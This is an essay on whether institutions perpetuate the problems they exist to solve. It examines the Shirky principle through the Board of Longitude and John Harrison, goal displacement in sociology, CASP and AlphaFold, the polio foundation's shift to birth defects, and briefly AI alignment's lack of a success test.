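# Unsolved Technical Problems and the Institutions That Live on Them

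## The suspicion that institutions keep their problems alive

Some technical problems stay unsolved for decades, and in that time grants, careers, journals and organisations grow up around them. Most of the people involved want the problem solved, but many would also lose something if it were. People have therefore long suspected that a field or agency that depends on a problem will keep it open, knowingly or not. Sociologists, economists and historians have each examined parts of this suspicion, in cases ranging from the eighteenth-century search for a way to determine longitude at sea to current research on AI safety.

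The best-known form of this suspicion comes from the American technology writer Clay Shirky. In 2010, at the South by Southwest conference in Austin, Texas, he said that "institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution". A history of the phrase, with the quotation as its title, dates the remark to March and reproduces a tweet of 14 March in which Jay Rosen, a professor at New York University, called it Shirky's "big idea". Within weeks, Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named it in *The Shirky Principle*, a post on the blog The Technium.

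The post contains three versions of the principle, and they differ on intent, as Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle*, a web guide to the adage, points out. In Shirky's sentence, institutions *try* to preserve the problem. In Kelly's gloss, they often "inadvertently perpetuate" it. A version further down, that every entity "tends to prolong" the problem it is solving, doesn't mention motive. It would fit both an agency that deliberately hides a cure and one that fails to notice a cure.

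Kelly's examples do not fully support the claim. Kelly writes that labour unions began as an answer to the exploitation of workers and now perpetuate management, because companies feel they need managers to offset a union. Kelly gives no figures, such as a comparison of firms with and without unions, and the problem that unions are said to perpetuate, management, is not the one they began as an answer to. The other examples come from *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Clay Christensen's book on how established firms miss new technology. Honda's hobby bikes were at first no threat to the big car makers, nor were cheap dot-matrix printers to the makers of offset presses, but both grew into serious products. In these cases the incumbents overlooked a solution rather than preserving a problem, and the newcomers got through anyway.

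Shirky's own case, from *Cognitive Surplus*, is stronger because it involves a deliberate act. PickupPal was a website that matched drivers with passengers going the same way. In May 2008 Trentway-Wagar, an Ontario bus company, asked the province's transport board to shut it down. Ontario law then allowed carpooling only between home and work, within municipal limits, with the same driver each day. The bus company won (Geist, *Ontario Transport Board Rules Against Pickup Pal*, 12 November 2008), and PickupPal had to pay $11,300 to the province and the company, according to Global News' *Ride share program to cease Ontario operations*.

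The legislature made the service legal again a little over five months after the bus company's victory, not within weeks as Shirky says. According to myparliament.ca's record, the bill was before the legislature from 28 October 2008 and became law on 23 April 2009. The new statute, the Government of Ontario's *Countering Distracted Driving and Promoting Green Transportation Act, 2009* (2009), allowed shared trips to any common destination in a vehicle seating ten or fewer, so long as the passengers only reimbursed expenses and the driver made no more than one such trip a day.

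So the attempt was real, deliberate and short-lived. It is also an odd model for science, because a technical problem can be solved, while no invention will end people's daily need to travel. Trentway-Wagar was fighting a competitor, which firms do all the time.

Within weeks of the talk, Tom Slee criticized a related essay by Shirky, *The Collapse of Complex Business Models* (2010). In *Wikibollocks*, Slee (2010) described it as five loosely connected anecdotes, chosen without regard to counter-examples such as the television networks that had cut their costs with reality shows. His complaint applies to the principle as well. Anecdotes can suggest a mechanism, but they cannot show how often it operates or what else might explain the same facts.

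### Four explanations for an open problem

The simplest explanation for why some problems persist is that they are difficult. Yaqub (2015) starts from an old puzzle in research policy about why a country could put a man on the moon but not improve life in its ghettos. Transport and telecommunications change very fast, while education and crime change far more slowly. Yaqub attributes part of this variation to politics, but progress can be slow even when nobody is trying to keep a problem alive.

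*Problem preservation* means acting, knowingly or not, so that a problem one is paid to solve stays unsolved. It happened in Hanoi around 1902, when the French colonial authorities paid one cent for every rat tail. According to a 2003 history by Vann, which Effectiviology quotes, residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, and health inspectors later found people in the suburbs raising rats for the bounty. The rat-catchers could produce more of the problem they were paid to reduce. Researchers can't do that with an unsolved conjecture, so insiders would have to preserve it through their control over who gets grants, whose results get a hearing, and who sees the data.

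*Selection for tractable work* needs no such motive, because researchers who pick problems that yield visible results keep their funding and posts. A field fills with such work whether or not it bears on the main problem, which can get little attention even when everyone is working hard and sincerely. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes this pattern in software engineering, where journals, hiring committees and funders reward new techniques. Replications and syntheses have to meet a higher standard, even when they would do more for collective understanding. One researcher consulted for the paper complained that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new'".

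*Lock-in* means that a field keeps to one approach because its money, reviewers and reputations already depend on it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) describes how lock-in can also affect funders. Policymakers, like researchers, have reason to back the AI technologies with the greatest present potential, even if this reduces variety that might prove useful later or in another country. A policymaker who wanted variety would still have to ask which lines of work were promising, and the researchers and companies who could answer know more than the policymaker and want the money. Kelly's printer and motorcycle examples fit here, as does the thesis of Shirky's essay on business models, that media companies *cannot* cut their costs.

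The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Budgets | Outsiders | When a solution appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Extra money buys little progress | Fail about as often as insiders | Insiders check it, accept it and move on |
| Problem preservation | Income depends on the problem staying open, and much of it goes to managing the problem | Meet obstruction, and more of it as they get closer | Insiders dispute it, bury it or redefine the problem |
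| Selection for tractable work | Money goes to projects with quick, visible results | Do well if they produce the same kind of work | Insiders welcome it, and few of them had been trying |
| Lock-in | Money concentrates on one approach | Do badly with a rival method, well with the usual one | Disbelief, then imitation |

Every row is consistent with a large budget and few results, so the budget column alone does almost nothing to tell the rows apart. The last column separates them best, but it can't be filled in until somebody solves the problem. More than one row is also likely to apply at once. A hard problem pushes people towards easier ones, and years of investment in the easier ones can lead to lock-in.

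### Whose interest?

The word "institution" also covers parties that may want different things. A researcher who solves a famous problem gains a reputation for life, but the researcher's institute may lose its reason to exist, and the expertise of colleagues elsewhere may lose its value. For a whole field to keep a problem open, every member able to solve it would have to give up that reputation for the benefit of the others, with nobody to enforce the agreement. This is a serious difficulty for the strong form of the suspicion. It is more plausible that a problem is being kept alive where a single body controls access to something everyone needs, such as a regulator's licence or the only large grant.

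Individual ambition can still slow a field down. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who weigh the rewards of a major discovery against the other projects they would have to set aside. Their choices may spread people across problems efficiently, but this isn't guaranteed. Academics often publish partial solutions to gain reputation. In the models, this affects who chooses to work on a problem, and it can surprisingly delay the solution if it deters important contributors, even though sharing partial results is supposed to speed everyone up.

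Secrecy can also slow progress on a problem. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) models a large project as a network of subtasks, some of which cannot start until others finish. Each subtask carries a reward for whoever first makes its solution public, and researchers choose when to share their results. A researcher who has finished one step may benefit from keeping it secret to get a head start on the next, while rivals duplicate the finished work. In the model, immediate sharing is necessary for a high rate of progress, and in many cases sufficient. To an outsider, withholding results could look just like an attempt to keep the problem alive, even though the researcher badly wants it solved and wants to be the one who solves it.

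The *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) describes a similar conflict. A result can gain value from being hard for other groups to replicate, so a laboratory has some reason not to make replication easy, while the agency that paid for the work wants results it can rely on.

Organisations have the simplest interest in a problem's survival, because their staff will need salaries next year no matter who solves it. Techdirt's *Institutions Will Seek To Preserve The Problem For Which They Are The Solution* recalls Upton Sinclair's older remark that a man is unlikely to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. Sinclair's remark is about individual belief. Like Shirky's, it is not a measurement, but it suggests how institutions might preserve problems even if all their employees are honest.

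### Why a list of old problems proves nothing

The lists that people often use to support the suspicion, of fifty-year-old problems and the institutes that have lived on them, leave out the problems that were solved. Vaccines had vastly reduced polio by the 1960s, and by the late 1980s children no longer needed vaccination against smallpox, as Blume (2008) recounts. Neither disease comes to mind as a problem that its institutions kept going, although the March of Dimes, the American polio charity, had to find another cause.

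A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with its own institution, and no institution keeps its problem alive. Ninety are fairly easy, with a 10% chance of being solved each year, and ten are hard, with a 1% chance. After fifty years, the expected number still unsolved is 90 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 easy problems and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6 hard ones. An observer would find six or seven unsolved problems, each with a fifty-year-old institution, and could easily conclude that the institutions were to blame.

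Causation may also run the other way. Governments and donors build permanent institutes for problems that smaller efforts, such as a single grant, have already failed to solve, so large institutions and hard problems would be found together even if the institutions were doing excellent work.

Institutions also leave the list, because one that closes after succeeding is no longer an example of an institution living on an unsolved problem. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed its Protein Structure Initiative, a large programme for determining the shapes of proteins, after an advisory council concluded that it had succeeded but had run its course.

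Selection alone could, however, produce a version of Shirky's principle. Econlib's *Activism and Institutional Gresham's Law* describes two hypothetical activist organisations working on the same social problem. As the problem eases, the conscientious one admits it and shrinks, while the other carries on and after some years is the one left. The surviving organisations would then be, on average, those least willing to stop, even if none had changed its character. This is a thought experiment without data, but it suggests how institutions could come to keep their problems alive without any bad faith at the outset.

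A fair test would take every problem that had an institution at some past date, including those since solved, and follow them all forward. It would also have to compare problems of similar difficulty, which is hard to do because a problem's difficulty is mostly clear only in hindsight.

### Knowing when a problem is solved

Much depends on whether the problem has a *success criterion*, an agreed test that lets outsiders tell whether somebody has solved it. A mathematical proof comes close to the ideal because a competent reader can check each step without trusting the author. A vaccine trial is nearly as good. Researchers give the vaccine to one group and not to another, then count who falls ill.

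Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson made such criteria one of three rules for technological fixes in a 2008 article in *Nature*, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises. They contrast vaccines with the teaching of reading. Vaccines have met opposition since they first appeared, but their effect is hard to dispute, so doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can coordinate around them. No method of teaching reading has won lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson find no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Their other two rules are that the technology should itself embody most of the link from cause to effect, and that research does best when it improves a standardised core that already works. Vaccines satisfy both. Reading instruction depends on training, incentives and school organisation, so its slow progress can be explained without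 supposing that anyone is keeping the problem alive.

Protein structure prediction shows how a criterion for success can affect an established field. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and for half a century scientists tried to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. In 1994 a group of them founded CASP, a contest held every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to determine, and submit predictions without seeing the results. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. On 30 November 2020 the organisers themselves announced, in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), that a solution had been found. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had scored above 90 out of 100 on about two-thirds of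 the targets, which means its remaining differences from the measured shapes were about the size of experimental error. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reported that it had beaten around 100 other teams.

The test had helped bring in the newcomer. Sosnick (2023) lists easily measured success among the features that made the problem attractive for AI, along with a vast search space and more than 100,000 known structures to learn from. Amateurs playing an online game called Foldit also worked out a protein structure that had stumped scientists for over ten years, and a leading journal published the result, as Akst reported in *Public Solves Protein Structure*.

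All this fits best in the difficulty row of the table, though the budget fits less neatly. NIH's grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists an award of $638,990 for the contest in fiscal 2021, and the record of the same title for fiscal 2024 lists the same sum. The contest also continued, choosing its new categories from areas where current AI methods still fall short, with John Jumper of Google DeepMind on its advisory board (CASP, 2026). One new category was immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first places in that category and several others, according to the Xinhua news agency report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026).

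The same kind of blind test that established AlphaFold's success also measures what remains unsolved, which gives the organisers a reply to a sceptic who could say they are finding themselves more work. Some people had declared the prediction of DNA and RNA shapes solved, but the 2024 round showed that the new methods usually did no better than classical ones. Still, the organisers had other problems to work on when they announced in 2020 that the protein problem was solved, so they had less to lose by being candid than a body with only one problem would have had.

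Alignment, the modern case, is the problem of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the aims their designers or users intend. It is the central technical problem of AI safety, the research field and organisations concerned with preventing serious harm from AI. There is no agreed test of whether it has been solved. Researchers can measure how a particular model behaves in a particular trial, but good behaviour there may not carry over to other situations or to a stronger model. Critics and defenders of the field can therefore each pick the row of the table they prefer, and there has been no announcement like that of November 2020 to show which side is wrong. The incentives differ from the bus company's in one respect, because an AI safety researcher who sincerely expects a catastrophe also expects to suffer from it, whereas Trentway-Wagar did not suffer from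 the inconvenience of carpooling.

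## The Board of Longitude, 1714 to 1828

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea and set out in law, in miles, how accurate the method had to be. The American Institute of Physics's *Book spotlight* (2025) puts the sum at more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman. The judges, later known as the Board of Longitude, had a long quarrel with the clockmaker John Harrison. Many people now remember them as astronomers who blocked the right answer because it wasn't theirs. Historians have been able to check this account against the Board's papers, which survive in sixty-eight volumes.

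### Two methods, two kinds of expert

Longitude is how far east or west one place is from another. The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, so one degree of longitude corresponds to four minutes of time. A navigator can work out the local time from the Sun's height. If it is ten in the morning on board when it is noon in Greenwich, the ship is 30 degrees west of Greenwich. Knowing the time in Greenwich is the hard part. Most sailors did not know it and used dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and course since the last known point.

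One answer was to take Greenwich time along in a clock. The clock only has to gain or lose the same amount every day, as Harrison explained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767). This daily gain or loss is the clock's rate, and a navigator who knows it can correct for it. At sea, though, motion and changes of temperature upset the rate. Half a degree of longitude is two minutes of time, so to stay accurate to half a degree over a six-week voyage to the West Indies, a clock had to stray from its rate by less than three seconds a day.

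The other answer was to use the Moon as a clock. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so its distance from a given star gives the time, if someone has calculated in advance when it will reach that distance. The navigator measured the angle between the Moon and a star, or the Sun, and the height of each above the horizon, then did a lengthy calculation. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle put the ship half a degree out in longitude. The method also needed better tables of the Moon's motion than Newton's theory could supply. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer provided them in the 1750s. Nevil Maskelyne, a Cambridge mathematician, tried Mayer's method on a voyage to St Helena in 1761 and arrived with an error of 1½ degrees, compared with up to 10 degrees by dead reckoning, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne*.

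Clockmakers learned their trade by working with springs, metals and friction, while the lunar method relied on mathematics and astronomy, and few people could judge both. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, when Harrison came to London for support, Edmond Halley, then the Astronomer Royal, received him warmly but felt unable to assess his work and sent him to a clockmaker.

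### The terms of the 1714 Act

The Longitude Act offered three rewards: £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, or sixty geographical miles, £15,000 for two-thirds of that distance and £20,000 for half of it (Royal Museums Greenwich, *Longitude Act 3*). Half of a reward was due when most of the commissioners agreed that the method worked within eighty miles of the shore, and the other half when a ship had sailed from Britain to the West Indies without exceeding the limits of error (Wise, 2015, *The Longitude Reward*). The commissioners could also spend £2,000 on experiments.

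The Board had a little over twenty members: admirals, the Speaker of the House of Commons, the president of the Royal Society, the Astronomer Royal, professors of mathematics from Oxford and Cambridge, and assorted peers, bishops and politicians. Astronomers and mathematicians therefore had seats by right, but clockmakers did not. Parliament also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea" (quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*), but set no numerical standard for this.

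The commissioners did not formally meet until 1737, 23 years after the board was established. Before then, individual commissioners turned down more than a hundred poor proposals, according to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022). A board protecting its salaries was therefore not the reason longitude remained unsolved during those years.

### Harrison's watch goes to sea

Harrison was a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. In 1736 he took his first sea clock to Lisbon and back, and on the way home he correctly told the ship's officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were sixty miles off course. The commissioners held their first recorded meeting the next year and paid him £250 towards a better clock. He later spent 19 years on a third clock, which never kept time well enough, before turning to a large watch that historians call H4. Until 1763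 he accounted for most of the commissioners' spending (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2011).

In November 1761 Harrison's son William left Portsmouth for Jamaica with H4. Popular histories report that the watch was 5.1 seconds slow on arrival. Jonathan Betts, a curator of historic clocks, calls the trial "next to useless", and Ocean Navigator gives good reasons to distrust the 5.1-second figure. The uncorrected error was more than three minutes, and the limit was about two. The error falls to 5.1 seconds only after a correction of 2.66 seconds a day for 81 days, and the Harrisons had not declared any rate before the voyage. A supporter, probably the astronomer James Short, published one afterwards, based on nine days of observations at Portsmouth. Jamaica's longitude was also uncertain, so it was not a reliable check on the watch.

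Harrison disagreed. The commissioners had refused to let him name somebody to check the computations, and then refused to give him a copy of them. When the figures came before Parliament three years later, he found that two of the three computations proved nothing and the third was in his favour. The commissioners paid him £1,500 and agreed to another trial.

The voyage to Barbados in 1764 was a better test. Maskelyne and another astronomer, Charles Green, went ahead to determine the island's longitude by astronomical observation, and Harrison had worked out a scale of temperature corrections for the watch. Over 47 days the watch was off by 39.2 seconds according to Wise, or 38.4 according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Either error is equivalent to a little under ten miles, about a third of the error allowed for the £20,000 reward. Maskelyne tried the lunar method on his voyage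 out and later said that his final observation was accurate to within half a degree, according to Royal Museums Greenwich (2013).

In February 1765 the Board confirmed that the watch had met the strictest limit, and then recommended new conditions. Under the Longitude Act of that May, Harrison would get £10,000 for explaining the watch and handing over his timekeepers. He would get the remaining £10,000, less some earlier payments, once other watches of the same kind had proved successful.

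Harrison had a strong case on procedure. By his account, Lord Sandwich, then the Board's president, had told William before the Barbados voyage that success would settle the matter. The new Act did not say how many watches Harrison must make or what trial they must pass. The Board took seven months to decide on a number and another eleven to propose a trial, in which the watches would spend ten months with Maskelyne at Greenwich and then two aboard a ship.

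He explained the watch in August 1765 and received the rest of the first half that October. The second half never came from the Board. In 1773, after he had petitioned Parliament, it voted him £8,750 instead. All told he received more than the famous £20,000:

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1737 | £250 | An improved sea clock |
| 1741 to 1760 | £3,000 in six payments | The third clock and two watches |
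| 1762 | £1,500 | After the Jamaica trial |
| 1764 | £1,000 | After the Barbados trial |
| 1765 | £7,500 | Explaining H4 and giving up the timekeepers |
| 1773 | £8,750 | Parliament's award |
| Total | £22,000 | |

### Did Maskelyne obstruct him?

Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in February 1765, which also made him a commissioner. Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995) did much to establish his modern reputation as the villain of the story. Higgitt (2015), a historian of the Board, notes that Sobel treats even Maskelyne's appointment over Harrison's ally Short as a sign of entrenched opinion against craftsmen and clocks.

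The case against Maskelyne has some merit. He championed the lunar method and ran the *Nautical Almanac*, the yearly tables that made it usable. In May 1766 the Board gave him Harrison's watch, H4, to test at Greenwich. It gained nearly 20 seconds a day at first, and after ten months Maskelyne concluded that it could not reliably keep longitude within a degree for six weeks. Harrison replied that Maskelyne had ignored the watch's rate, which Harrison had altered in an experiment before giving it up. The watch had gained 16.9 seconds a day in its first undisturbed six weeks. Harrison wrote that, once corrected for this rate, it stayed within the limits for any six weeks except those of severe frost or when Maskelyne had stood it upright. He also complained that the watch sat behind glass in a south-east window while the thermometer was in the shade.

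Harrison's objection is partly sound, because a test that ignores the watch's rate measures the wrong thing. But by Harrison's own description, Maskelyne compared each later period with the one before it, which is close to what a captain would do with a rate measured before sailing. Harrison had also chosen his rate after seeing the results, as his side had done with the Jamaica trial, and he left out the calculations.

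The dates weaken the larger charge against Maskelyne. He was not yet a commissioner when the Board turned down the Jamaica result in 1762, or when an Act of 1763 was meant to make Harrison reveal the watch's workings to eleven witnesses. His first meeting was the one at which the Board split the reward. According to Royal Museums Greenwich (2011), the historians Derek Howse and Humphrey Quill both concluded that he ran the Greenwich trial fairly, though he could have given the Harrisons more leeway in interpreting it. He was also among those who proposed William Harrison for the Royal Society in the same year that the dispute hardened. Royal Museums Greenwich (2011) finds no evidence that he sought a longitude reward once he was a commissioner.

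Historians who have worked through the archive think that most of the commissioners were simply worried about whether anyone else could make the watch, since a single instrument was of little use to a navy. Harrison answered that Thomas Mudge, a watchmaker who had seen H4 in pieces, had told the Commons he could make one just as good, and that the price would fall to about £100 within a few years. The Board checked by paying another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, to copy H4. Kendall delivered the copy in January 1770, a panel judged it identical to the original, and James Cook took it to the Pacific. The Board is unlikely to have wanted to suppress the watch, since it published the drawings and paid for a duplicate. However, it refused to lend Harrison his own watch while he was supposed to be making more, saying Kendall needed it.

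Siegel's *Law and Longitude* considers how a court might have ruled and finds the Board's reading of the 1714 Act reasonable and free of improper bias. Harrison had asked why Parliament specified a trial at all if the commissioners could add others, which is still a good question. The Board's minutes are not a neutral record, because they often rest on one person's notes. Cambridge Digital Library warns that after 1765 that person was in many cases Maskelyne.

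### The Board after the clock

*The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the commissioners became a standing board, with regular meetings and a secretary, only between the early 1760s and 1773. It attributes the change largely to their need to defend their decisions about Harrison and two rival schemes. The institution therefore took shape when workable answers arrived, the opposite of what Shirky's principle predicts. By then some members had a small financial stake in its meetings. Harrison noted that the professors and the president of the Royal Society received £15 for each day they attended.

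Longitude still needed work, because chronometers, as sea clocks like Harrison's came to be called, were too expensive for wide use until the 1800s. *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) describes how the navigator on Cook's expeditions used dead reckoning from day to day, took a fix with the sea clock every few weeks, and periodically reset the clock by the Moon. The Board paid clockmakers to make chronometers cheaper, paid human "computers" to calculate the *Almanac*, and sent astronomers to the Pacific. Rewards made up only about a third of its spending over its whole life.

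Some of the Board's later work had much less to do with longitude. According to Cambridge Digital Library, it took on the rewards for finding a north-west passage to the Pacific and for sailing close to the North Pole in 1818, and agreed to support a new observatory at the Cape of Good Hope in 1822. This resembles *goal succession*, in which an organisation that has reached its goal adopts a new one instead of closing. But the Arctic rewards came from an Act of Parliament, so the Board was not simply inventing work for itself.

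Parliament abolished the Board in 1828, after a decade of both expansion and crisis. The reasons are less clear. The Board's bound volume of Acts lacks the one that dissolved it, but includes a request that Thomas Young, the secretary, give the Commons the final accounts and any petitions about the *Almanac*. Errors in such tables had already annoyed the mathematician Charles Babbage. Money and the *Almanac* are therefore plausible grievances, but this evidence doesn't show that either brought the Board down. Success at finding longitude can't be the whole explanation, because much of the Board's work continued. The Admiralty and the Royal Society divided its duties, Young joined Edward Sabine and Michael Faraday on a committee to advise the Admiralty, and the *Almanac* is still in print.

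### What the numbers settled

The accuracy limits in the 1714 Act obliged a board with several astronomers on it to certify that a watch had passed. Without those limits, the commissioners could have gone on calling the watch promising for years, as they had after the Jamaica trial. The Act also favoured no particular method, since it rewarded a result.

The prize threshold specified only the accuracy required on one voyage. It left open whether a clock's rate had to be declared in advance, how to establish the longitude of the destination, and whether a second clock had to be built. Each omission led to a dispute. Prizes for mathematical proofs, such as the Millennium Prizes, avoid the last of these disputes because anyone can copy a proof.

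It is less certain that the money prompted the solutions. According to Works in Progress, the headline prize did little. The commissioners waited 23 years for a serious candidate and 41 for Mayer, who wrote to the Admiralty only after his friends had pressed him. On this view, the smaller grants mattered more because Harrison could not have continued without them. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, give the prize more credit. Using a new dataset of chronometer inventors, they argue that the prize attracted key people, progress payments financed the research, and patents, which the Act allowed, encouraged disclosure.

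Paying for progress can discourage recipients from finishing, because they have an income for as long as the problem stays open. Economists call such expected future income a *continuation value*. Harrison's grants averaged about £140 a year between 1737 and 1760, so his continuation value was modest compared with the £20,000 he stood to gain by finishing.

Some judges also had a stake in one approach, and the numbers did not remove that conflict. Maskelyne made observations against which the Board tested other methods, then helped rule on those methods. As Higgitt observes, this left him open to criticism from anyone hoping for a reward. Simple safeguards were available and sometimes used. When William Harrison accused him in Barbados of being a rival, Maskelyne and his companion took turns observing in front of witnesses. Kendall stood down from the panel that judged his copy of H4, and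 William Harrison took his place. At Greenwich, H4 was kept in a box with two locks, and a retired naval officer brought the second key. According to Harrison, some of these officers could barely climb the hill, and nobody was checking the clock with which H4 was compared.

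## Sociologists discover that organisations outlive their goals

In the twentieth century, sociologists began to study goal succession, which the Board of Longitude's later work resembled. They also described *goal displacement*, in which an organisation comes to pursue its procedures, budget or survival instead of its stated purpose. Both differ from problem preservation, because an organisation can neglect or drop a problem without doing anything to keep it unsolved.

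### How an organisation loses sight of its purpose

In 1911 the German-born sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy" to explain why Germany's socialist parties and trade unions, which professed to be democratic and radical, became neither. Blau, Perrow and colleagues describe the process in *Organizations*. A party needs central control and an administrative staff to win elections, and a union needs them to bargain. As the leaders gain experience and win victories, the members come to depend heavily on them. Since the radical programme requires a strong organisation, the leaders give more and more of their attention to strengthening the organisation and protecting it from conservative opponents. Eventually they replace the programme with a milder one that those opponents will tolerate. Militancy also seems riskier to the leaders because they could lose the status and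 comforts of office.

Nobody in this account has to betray the cause, since each concession protects the organisation that the cause needs. But the iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. The International Typographical Union, a printers' union in North America, had two internal parties that competed for control. Its many clubs and strong local branches gave opponents of the leadership places to organise.

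In 1947 Reinhard Bendix raised a more useful objection, which Banton and Sills quote in *Voluntary Associations*. A ruling clique, he wrote, cannot deliberately prevent an organisation's success while everybody else agrees on what success is and how to reach it. It can impose its own idea of success only where people disagree widely about both. If Bendix was right, leaders have little room for goal displacement when the criterion for success is clear.

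In a 1940 essay on bureaucratic personality, the American sociologist Robert Merton shifted attention from leaders to ordinary officials. An agency wants its staff to treat like cases alike, so it makes rules and insists that they follow them strictly. The officials gradually come to value the rules for their own sake. They apply them even to cases the rules did not foresee, and the agency then fails to achieve what the rules were for. Merton called this the displacement of goals. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits Michels with noticing it first, but Michels's party leaders gained something from the change, while Merton's officials are mostly following a habit. A modern example would be a funding agency that set out to support good research and ended up counting papers.

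Perrow thought that sociologists had applied the idea too freely. Many of their examples showed only outdated or inefficient procedures, or a researcher's unrealistic standards, rather than a change of goal. Many organisations would also fall into disorder if employees could ignore any rule they thought pointless. Slow progress in an institute full of paperwork may therefore result from ordinary bad management.

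In a 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Philip Selznick found a source of pressure outside the organisation. The TVA was a US federal agency whose work included flood control, fertiliser production and public electric power, and it had powerful opponents in its own region. It brought some of them into its leadership, which sociologists call co-optation, and this gave them a say in its policies. The agency kept its main programmes going, but to keep local support for public power, it directed its help towards relatively well-off farmers rather than needy ones.

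All of this could happen without anybody wanting the original problem to last. Poor farmers in the Tennessee Valley went without help because richer ones had more influence, and the TVA did not need them to stay poor. These studies also each cover one organisation or a small group, so they share the main weakness of Shirky's anecdotes.

### The polio foundation

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American polio charity that later became the March of Dimes, is a rare case of an organisation that clearly reached its goal. President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk, founded it in January 1938 and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. It collected small gifts from tens of millions of people through 3,100 local chapters run almost entirely by volunteers. The foundation spent the money on virus research, professional training, public information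 and patient care. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the foundation had a budget of $3 million in 1940. By 1953 its yearly budget had passed $50 million, and it was spending 25 times as much on polio as the National Institutes of Health.

The foundation supported both Jonas Salk, who was developing a vaccine at the University of Pittsburgh, and Albert Sabin, who was developing a different one, even though its large income from one disease gave it an obvious motive to let the research drag on. It paid for the 1954 field trial of Salk's vaccine, which involved 1.8 million schoolchildren, according to the March of Dimes' own history. The March of Dimes' *Uniting to Beat Polio* reports that the vaccine proved 80 to 90 per cent effective. The government licensed it on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. The foundation then bought vaccine to give free to many thousands of children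 and kept funding Sabin, whose oral vaccine was licensed in 1962. New cases in the United States fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

O'Connor had seen what this would mean for the foundation, according to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), which draws on the foundation's archives. In 1951, the year Salk began work on the vaccine, O'Connor had lunch with Melvin Glasser, whom he knew from the Red Cross. He compared himself to the head of General Motors, said that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete", and invited Glasser to take charge of worrying about the future.

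Glasser, who was responsible for planning the foundation's future after polio, commissioned opinion research. Early in 1954 the Gallup organisation surveyed 2,000 members of the public, as well as chapter leaders and volunteers. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other health problems if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. Planning then slowed for 18 months because Glasser was helping to direct the polio vaccine trial.

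David Sills, a sociologist at the Columbia bureau, published *The Volunteers* in 1957. Anderson explains in a review, also titled *The Volunteers*, that the book is chiefly about how local members came to join, what satisfactions they found in the work and how they saw the organisation. Sills reported that most people join a voluntary association only after somebody asks them to, so a volunteer may have had no special concern about polio at first. He predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully to the loss of its main goal because its volunteers had already made it "something other than a special purpose association".

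Ten years later Sills judged that his prediction had been correct, and the foundation had survived. The prediction was fairly safe, because O'Connor had been preparing for the change since 1951, had hired Sills's own bureau to help, and had settled on arthritis and birth defects with his advisers in November 1956. The volunteers were also less attached to the organisation than Sills's argument implies, since many left during the transition.

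### Choosing another disease

The foundation chose its new problem partly to suit the organisation it already had. Glasser drew up 28 criteria, one of which was that the problem should threaten people in every region and class, so that the foundation could keep asking nearly everyone for a small gift. O'Connor thought the ailments of old age would not interest the chapters. Mental illness would have left the volunteers with too little to do. But Glasser also looked for problems other national agencies were neglecting, and the leaders preferred ones that had solutions.

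In July 1958 O'Connor announced a programme that covered arthritis, birth defects, viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. An arthritis charity had asked him to wait a year. He replied that diseases "are not the personal property of individual organizations".

The public was not persuaded, and donations fell for ten years from their 1954 peak of more than $64 million. They did not regain that level until the 1980s, even without allowing for inflation. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. O'Connor ended the patient-aid programme in 1960. Income rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had handed its arthritis work to a reorganised charity and concentrated on birth defects.

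This history is strong evidence against problem preservation. The foundation stood to receive tens of millions of dollars a year for as long as the problem lasted, yet it paid for the research and the trial that ended that income. It tried to survive by looking for another goal, which O'Connor defended by saying that closing would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". The prospect of a new goal may even have made success easier to accept, because O'Connor had learned from the surveys that the public would probably follow him to another disease.

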